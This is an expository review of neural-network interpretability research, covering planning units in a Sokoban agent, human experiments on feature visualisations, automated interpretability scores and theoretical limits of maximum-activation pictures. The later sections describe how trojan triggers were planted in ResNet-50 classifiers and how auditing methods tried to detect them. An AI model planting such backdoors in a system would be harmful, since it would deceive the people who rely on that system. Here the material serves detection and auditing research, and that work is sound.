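In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such games that learns from rewards and has no built-in model of the game. Its solve rate improves by 4.7% when it receives the first picture of a level ten times before it has to move. This suggests that the network plans ahead, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same benefit.

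The version that later researchers studied has three recurrent layers, each with 32 units, and updates them three times per move. The layers are LSTMs with convolutional filters, so each unit has one activation for every square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next arrive. Either could also predict "never". A probe given only the 32 activations at a square did far better than one given only the board's contents there. The activations therefore contained information about future moves, although the network might not have used it. Bush and colleagues then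 altered the activations and report that this could make the player form and carry out a different plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in single units of a separately trained DRC. They inspected all 96 units and identified 59 "path channels". Of these, 20 represented future pushes of boxes, 10 represented future moves of the player, and 29 combined several directions. High activation of a "box right" unit at a square, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. If two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions, some units store the later push until the earlier one is over.

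Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by erasing what the units had stored from earlier steps and recomputing their activations from a single observation. This removed the units' memory without giving them values that the network would not normally produce. The solve rate dropped by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 units. Erasing the memory of a random set of 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of units does not fully explain the difference.

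They also changed activations to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen. The table gives the success rates over 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers altered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Units that pool the next move across all squares | 99.7% |
| Units that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Units for future pushes and player moves together | 88.1% |
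| Units for future pushes | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for pushes | 82.5% |
| Units for future player moves | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for player moves | 20.7% |

The two highest rates are weak evidence of planning, because those units represent only the next move and pass it to the output. The 86.3% for future pushes is better evidence that the network acts on the stored plan. That rate is only slightly higher than the one for the probe directions, though, and the margins of error overlap. For the player's own moves, the units clearly did better than the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the 53.2% rate by noting that these units matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when the player was pushing one.

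As with the curve detectors, the weights suggest how the process works. Some filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and negative activations at walls stop the path. The researchers predicted that strengthening these filters would help the network sustain longer paths. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level despite having trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This test is demanding because the network had to do something new, but it involved only one level.

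### Labour and coverage

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. Their study covers ten units in a layer of several hundred. They say synthesised images and dataset examples made the basics clear at first glance, and both can be looked up for other units in seconds. Most of the extra work went into checking that first impression and filling in the details.

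The CLIP study covered more units in less depth. The researchers labelled more than 1,500 images to examine a few of the roughly 2,560 units in one layer. They also used pictures and printed words to classify a sample of 50 units, and judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. With a sample of this size, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

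Labelling every unit would not fully explain the network. When Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used an average of three units per ImageNet class, the correct class was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often recognise personal photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city and no clear combination of units, such as "California" and "city", that represented it.

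Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of their network's 96 recurrent units (78%) and could not find a pattern in the other 21. They describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, but their coverage is still much greater than in the other two cases. The network is small, and its grids of activations line up with the board. A recording of a game also shows where every box and player went next, so a program can score how well a unit predicts those moves. Taufeeque and colleagues used such scores to label units automatically in four more networks, where they found similar path channels. ImageNet has no comparable record of where the curves are, so Cammarata had to label the images by hand.

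## Experiments on what people learn from the images

Few units will ever get the months of checking that the curve detectors did, so it matters how much people learn from a first glance at the pictures. Experiments can test this by showing people a unit's pictures and asking them to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. This is a stricter test than asking them to name the unit, as Bau and colleagues did with generator units, because each prediction can be checked against the unit's actual response.

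### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each trial concerns one unit of InceptionV1, and the unit's activation is the average over its feature map.

1. The participant sees reference images that excite the unit strongly and others that excite it as little as possible, usually nine of each.
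2. Two new ImageNet photographs appear between them. One comes from the top of the unit's range of activations and the other from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The program reveals the right answer.

The reference images are either dataset examples or images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images. The ranges are plus or minus two standard errors.

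| Reference images | Synthesised | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants were close to chance without any reference images, so people do learn something about a unit from synthesised images. They learned more from dataset examples. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner with dataset examples and were more confident in those answers. The size of the advantage for dataset examples is less certain than its direction, because the same arrangement of images gave a gap of 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

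Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published pictures are not very unrepresentative, though an experiment with ten people could easily miss a modest difference.

Participants sometimes answered correctly without a clear idea of the unit. Some found the synthesised images exhausting to make sense of, and Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people chose correctly.

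### Real photographs as both clue and question

The task may favour dataset examples because its questions also use real photographs. Suppose a unit responds to fur, and the nine photographs that activate it most strongly all show dogs on lawns. A participant who concludes that the unit responds to grass will still choose correctly if the new photograph shows another dog on a lawn. A synthesised image of fur alone would show more accurately what the unit responds to, but might not lead to more correct answers.

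Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, so the test should use such images. That is a good reason to use the task to measure prediction, but it doesn't show that people learned what causes the activation, which synthesised images are supposed to reveal.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this directly in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who thought that the fur unit responded to grass would now tend to choose wrongly, because both copies come from the same photograph and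 covering the fur lowers the activation more than covering the grass.

The main experiment had five groups of 50 online workers, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Dataset examples, alone or in one of two modified forms | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

One modified form mixed dataset examples with synthesised images. The other blurred each photograph except the patch that affected the unit most. Even this strong hint about the cause did not raise the score above that of ordinary photographs.

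People did fairly well without any references because the photograph itself contains clues. Someone who always chose the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the two researchers who led the study also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers.

In this experiment, dataset examples lost the lead they had in 2020, which fits the suspicion that some of that lead came from a general resemblance between clue and question. The evidence isn't conclusive because all the scores with references are within a few points of one another, and a hard task can hide real differences. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that synthesised images are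 especially good at revealing causes.

This result concerns one method and one network. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on the same task with 174 people, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. VITAL's images later did best in a similar test. A better method can therefore help, but each comparison comes from the developers of the winning method.

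### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, dates from 2014, and there was reason to hope that later networks would be easier to understand. A larger network can give more features their own units. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this hope with the forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

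People shown dataset examples answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. In every network tested with both kinds of image, people did better with dataset examples than with synthesised images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the transformers only with dataset examples because they knew of no generally accepted way to synthesise images for transformers.

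A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input gave clearer synthesised images than most networks, and people did significantly better with them than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50. This is consistent with the idea that the noise in such images partly reflects the network. Dataset examples were still much more helpful.

The average of 80% comes from a test in which the two photographs are from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50 networks with less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first of these steps, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. They did not try the harder levels with synthesised images, because people's scores had already been fairly low with the most extreme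 photographs.

A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than all but 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million. People who had learned what a unit generally responds to should have done well with such a photograph, so the drop suggests that they had learned mainly what its few most extreme examples look like. Gale and colleagues' monarch butterfly unit shows how little those examples may reveal about the other images a unit responds to.

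The harder questions would be unfair if a unit did one thing at its strongest activations and another at moderate ones. The researchers found that the distribution of activations tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak. This makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of image can overlap in how strongly they excite a unit. CLIP's unit for African countries had a smooth enough range of activations to label, yet its strong and moderate examples looked quite different.

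### Replacing the participants with a calculation

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares the images using DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

Let $q^+$ be the new photograph that excites the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that excites it weakly. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strong and weak reference images, and $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. For each photograph the program calculates how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

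$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The difference between these numbers then gives the probability of a right answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly a larger difference raises the probability. The researchers tuned it on 5% of the units that people had already rated. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.1 and their difference is 0.4. If $\alpha$ were 5, the probability would be 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

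The scores correlate closely with human accuracy, at 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across whole networks. About 30 people judged each unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that chance variation in their answers would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82 across units.

They also made predictions before collecting any responses. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they chose the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out those that people had already rated, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the agreement with old data, because they could not have fitted the measure to responses they had not yet collected.

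The program let the researchers examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units that scored near chance. Units in wider layers scored higher. This would be expected if wide layers are less likely to store several features in one unit, but they may also differ in other aspects of design. Sparse autoencoder features showed no systematic advantage over the original units in a first, exploratory comparison.

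The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Ranadive and colleagues found a similar early peak in class selectivity.

The untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour. A high score therefore shows only that a unit's extreme photographs look alike and differ from those at the other extreme. It needn't mean that the unit has learned a concept or that the network uses it. The measure also has the same limits as the task it imitates, including its use of extreme photographs.

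*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically scores how clearly a feature's examples share a theme and whether they contain several unrelated themes, and compares these scores with human judgements. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives a version of the forced-choice test to a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The model receives examples of a sparse autoencoder feature and predicts which of two images activates it more. The test covers 1,000 features, with five image pairs for each. In some trials, the model also receives edited images in which the researchers have strengthened or suppressed the feature, so the clues include the effect of changing it. Before sampling, the study excludes features that respond more to backgrounds, so its results describe a selected group.

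### Right answers by elimination

A participant can also solve the forced-choice task without knowing what excites the unit. If all the weak references show maize and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often this works by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal little about what excites it.

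| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |

Both control scores were significantly above 50%, so some of the original correct answers probably came from elimination. Elimination also worked better for the ResNet. Subtracting each network's control score from its original score leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two networks reverses.

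The reversal depends on how the scores are corrected for guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 60% means that they solved 20% of the ResNet's trials by elimination and guessed the rest, while 83% means that they solved 66% with all the references. The strong references therefore let people solve 46 of the 80 trials in every hundred that they could not solve by elimination, or 57.5%. The same calculation gives 56.9% for the transformer, so the two networks are about equal by this measure. The safest conclusion is that the task can't separate networks whose scores are this close.

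The automated score includes the same shortcut. Rearranging its formula gives

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \left[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\right] + \left[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\right]$$

The first bracket uses only the strong references and the second only the weak ones. In the earlier example each bracket equals 0.2, so half the evidence for the right answer comes from the weak references. This helps the score match human answers in this task, but a high value also partly reflects how easy it is to recognise images that leave the unit inactive.

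### Asking where a feature is and what it is

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. They tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a MACO image, nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each example. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

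The score for a click depends on its percentile $p$ among all the points of the new photograph's heatmap, and on the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's average value:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average value lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 90th scores 0.75 and one at the 40th scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a point of average activation, although the researchers treat it as chance. Random clicks in this example would average only 0.35, so scores aren't perfectly comparable between concentrated and diffuse features.

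The table gives the median click score, multiplied by 100, and the median similarity between different people's descriptions of a feature. The first two networks learned from labelled photographs. The DINO models learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

| Network | Location of clicks | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
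| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B did better in both tasks than the last four networks, which are the same size. The comparison may favour it somewhat, because the researchers chose features that mattered for sorting photographs into ImageNet classes. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but scored worst on them, so confidence is a poor measure of whether someone has understood a feature.

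Colin and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated because none of the correlations was significant. With only six networks, however, a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance. Their estimates for ImageNet accuracy, between −0.48 and −0.60, are close to the correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks. Together, the two studies support a moderate negative relationship better than they support no relationship.

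The concentration of a network's features predicted its scores much better, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. A feature that occupies one small area is naturally easier to point to, but people's descriptions also fitted the examples better for networks with concentrated features. The 2023 study found no reliable pattern of this kind among individual units. The difference might come from the switch to sparse autoencoder features or from comparing whole networks, but six networks are too few to tell.

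### From a unit's response to the network's answer

In all these tasks, people predict the response of one unit or feature. Colin and colleagues chose features that contribute to a classification, which makes it more likely that participants are predicting something the network uses, but they still don't predict the classification.

A participant can correctly predict how a unit responds to a change in an image but wrongly predict how the network's answer changes. With Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, a participant who understood the lettering unit perfectly would know that covering the lettering lowers the unit's activation. If they also predicted that the network would no longer answer "car", they would probably be wrong, because that answer depended most on the wheel.

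Researchers have tested whether other kinds of explanation help people predict or judge a model's final decisions. According to Borowski and colleagues, studies that found a benefit only slightly outnumbered those with inconclusive or negative results. Researchers could test pictures of units in the same way by showing participants the units that contribute most to a classification, covering part of the photograph and asking whether the network's answer will change.

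## Tests with known answers, and what can be proved

Researchers who deliberately build a fault into a network know what a good explanation should reveal. They can then test whether pictures help people find out how the whole network behaves, not just how one unit responds. Researchers have also compared how a network processes synthesised images and photographs, and proved that a unit's maximum reveals little by itself.

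### Planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet-50 to have twelve faulty associations, or trojans, each linking a trigger to a wrong answer. For example, the network often classifies a picture containing a fork as a cicada. Test photographs reveal such a fault only if some of them contain the trigger, but a synthesised image might reveal it without them because it is derived from the network itself.

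The researchers planted the faults by training the network for two more epochs on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often they work |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to the picture | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82.0% to 100% |
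| Object naturally in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph, and the other half worked only on photographs of one class. The green star, for instance, produced the answer "orangutan" only in photographs of wallets.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of synthesising images. Each method made 100 images per fault, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

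| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fourier method, picturing the output unit | No convincing success |
| Fourier method, picturing inner units | No convincing success |
| TABOR, designed to recover planted triggers | No convincing success |
| Image drawn by a small network, picturing inner units | In between |
| Adversarial patch, optimised to cause the wrong answer | In between |
| Image drawn by a small network, picturing the output unit | Among the best |
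| Patches from a learned image generator, two versions | Among the best |
| SNAFUE, which finds natural images similar to such patches | Among the best |

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random among all eight options, they knew it about 42% of the time. No method worked for the style triggers. People did best with all the images together, but the advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant.

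For each fault, the researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the last layer before the output and picked the ten units that most raised the score for the wrong answer. Pictures of these ten inner units helped less than pictures of the output unit. This may be because several units together recognise a trigger, and because many of the ten also respond to things unrelated to it.

The 16 saliency methods had an easier task, because the images already contained a patch trigger. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

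A real fault would probably be harder to find, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong, the triggers were easy to recognise, and a real investigator has no list of eight options. The benchmark also has only twelve faults, so the methods could rank differently on another set.

### Later results on the same network

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest to beat the 49%. An entry called RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the image-generator method, set a new record. Teams also tried to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any means they liked. These were their guesses:

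| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

This is much better than the earlier results might suggest, since the teams had no options to choose from. However, both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a normal one. TextCAVs, for example, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept such as "carrot" and identifies concepts that affect the score more in the faulty network. An investigator who suspects an unknown fault will often have no normal network for comparison. TextCAVs also produces lists of words rather than pictures, so its success isn't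 evidence for synthesised images.

Prototype Generation found that maximising a class score tended to hide the planted trigger behind the ordinary features of the class. For example, a network may classify some pictures of potted plants as punching bags, but the image that most strongly activates its "punching bag" unit can still show only punching bags. The paper changed the objective to reduce this problem but did not eliminate it. No entry solved the style triggers, so it is unclear whether the methods miss them or people can't recognise them in the images.

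### Telling a faulty network from a normal one

A less demanding test is whether a fault changes the pictures at all. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained or collected 24 unusual versions of ResNet-50 and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. They used four kinds of saliency map and one kind of synthesised image, the caricature. They made each caricature by starting from a photograph $x$ and searching for the image $x'$ that maximises $\langle f_l(x'), f_l(x)\rangle$, where $f_l$ gives the activations of layer $l$. The caricature exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in the photograph.

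To measure how unusual a picture $z$ is, they compared it with the pictures $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ that the normal networks gave for the same photograph:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to each } z_i}{\text{average distance between the } z_i}$$

A separate network estimated how different two pictures look. If $z$ is on average 0.6 from the normal pictures, and those pictures are on average 0.5 from one another, $A$ is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A method detected a network if the network's average $A$ over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network. The table shows how many networks each method detected. Integrated gradients is a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the photograph.

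| What was unusual about training | Networks | Caricatures | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Images in altered styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to adversarial changes | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Class number printed on some images | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
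| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did best in the first three rows, but most of those networks were noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. A planted trigger lowered accuracy by at most one point, so it is useful that caricatures detected all six networks that had one. The caricatures were much less reliable at showing which images contained the trigger. In the deepest layer tested, they ranked images with the trigger as more unusual than images without it 69% to 93% of the time, but in earlier layers the rate was often close to the 50% expected by chance.

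The method's complete failure on missing classes is partly due to the test's design. Fifty random photographs from 1,000 classes have about a 5% chance of including the missing class, so the method would usually have had to detect a change in pictures of other things. Like the benchmark of planted flaws, the test also assumes that normal networks are available for comparison.

### Photographs and synthesised images inside the network

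A synthesised image and a photograph can excite the same unit for different reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Don't trust your eyes* by comparing the activations each image produces in all the layers below the unit. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because each should respond to one known class.

Let $r_{same}$ be the average rank correlation between a layer's activations for two photographs of the same class, and $r_{diff}$ the average for photographs of different classes. Let $r_{syn}$ be the average correlation between a class's photographs and its synthesised images. The score for the layer is

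$$\frac{r_{syn} - r_{diff}}{r_{same} - r_{diff}}$$

A score of 1 means that the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them only as closely as photographs of other classes do. If the correlations are 0.5 for photographs of the same class, 0.3 for photographs of different classes and 0.32 for the synthesised image and photographs of its class, the score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1.

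Geirhos and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of ten random classes. The similarity score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar kind of image would score as badly as synthesised images. In two other collections of photographs, one of which had no ImageNet classes, pictures of the same class were processed much more alike than synthesised images and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. They conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

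We have good reason to expect a valid picture to score fairly high on this check in the middle layers, where many units respond to parts of objects. A picture that shows what makes the network answer "cat" should presumably activate some of the same units for ears and fur as photographs of cats do.

But the score can penalise a good synthesised image. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which raise $r_{same}$, while an ideal synthesised image would leave them out. The correlation compares activations position by position, so ears in an unusual part of the picture would count as a mismatch. The score is also unstable in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than others. If $r_{same}$ and $r_{diff}$ differ by only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in $r_{syn}$ moves the score by 0.5. The researchers excluded only layers where the difference was below 0.01.

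A low score therefore suggests that one can't use the picture to work out which middle-layer units lead the network to recognise a photograph, but it doesn't prove that the picture shows the wrong thing. The results cover only output units of one network, so the score for a typical inner unit could be different.

Even a visualisation that passed the check could mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass and a visualisation that shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The image would pass, but a viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to cows. Dataset examples pass almost by definition because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

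Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, report that their images do pass. They adjust the pixels directly instead of the waves, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, and use random transformations. On ResNet-18, three of their example images had average similarities of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54, compared with 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 for the Fourier method's images of the same classes. Across 11 classes, their images averaged 0.54, and photographs of the same class averaged 0.50.

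These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Geirhos and colleagues compared each synthesised image with individual photographs, while Tagade and Rumbelow compared theirs with the average activations of 100 photographs. An image that combines the typical features of a class can be closer to that average than any real photograph, without closely resembling any of them. Tagade and Rumbelow also tuned the transformations for path similarity, so a high score was partly what they were aiming for. Still, their result shows that synthesised images don't have to score low. The method succeeded with three of the four secret triggers, which suggests that its images can also be informative, but doesn't show that the high similarity was the reason.

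### What the maximum can tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They then determined whether a better method could guarantee a reliable picture, by considering an ideal one that always finds the true maximum and minimum.

Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$, with pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. The ideal method returns the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations:

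$$\Phi(f) = (x_{min},\ x_{max},\ f_{min},\ f_{max})$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule, such as a formula or a person's judgement, that predicts the unit's activation for every possible image from these four items. Its error, $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$, is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations over all images.

Proposition 1 says that there is a decoder for which every unit satisfies

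$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \leq \frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

The decoder predicts the midpoint every time. If activations run from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. The prediction requires no information about what the two images look like.

Theorem 1 says that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same general kind, with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

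$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \geq \frac{f'_{max} - f'_{min}}{2}$$

An image with a single pixel of brightness $x$ shows why. Suppose one unit computes $x^{10}$ and another computes $1 - (1 - x)^{10}$. Both increase with $x$, from 0 for a black pixel to 1 for a white one, so the ideal method returns the same result for both.

| Brightness | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
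| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a brightness of 0.5, the two units' activations are 0.998 apart. If the same prediction is used for both units, the two errors add up to at least 0.998, so at least one is 0.499 or more. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by exactly 0.499 for each unit. A prediction of 0.9 is closer for the second unit but wrong by 0.899 for the first.

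The proof uses two piecewise linear functions, which make the gap as large as the full range. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs to its maximum by halfway and stays there. A large enough ReLU network can compute either function exactly, and each function is the best possible fit to some set of training data. Knowing that a unit is part of a trained network therefore doesn't rule out either function.

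Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint and let $\mathbf{1}$ be 1 when the condition beside it is true and 0 otherwise. Unless $f$ is constant, there is again an $f'$ of the same kind with the same visualisation for which

$$\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m} \rVert_\infty \geq 1$$

so the decoder gives the wrong answer for at least one image. In the one-pixel example, a brightness of 0.5 leaves the first unit near its minimum and the second near its maximum, and either answer is wrong for one of them.

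Geirhos and colleagues extended the analysis to units about which the researcher knows more:

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can predict the activation, exactly or approximately | Can tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
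| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
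| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, though a prediction may be right for a particular unit. The assumptions can still help somewhat. For convex units, for example, the theorem's guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

A limit on the rate determines the function only if it is strict enough. If the activation goes from 0 to 1 as brightness goes from 0 to 1, and it can't rise faster than 1 per unit of brightness, it must equal the brightness. If it can rise twice as fast, both functions from the proof are possible again.

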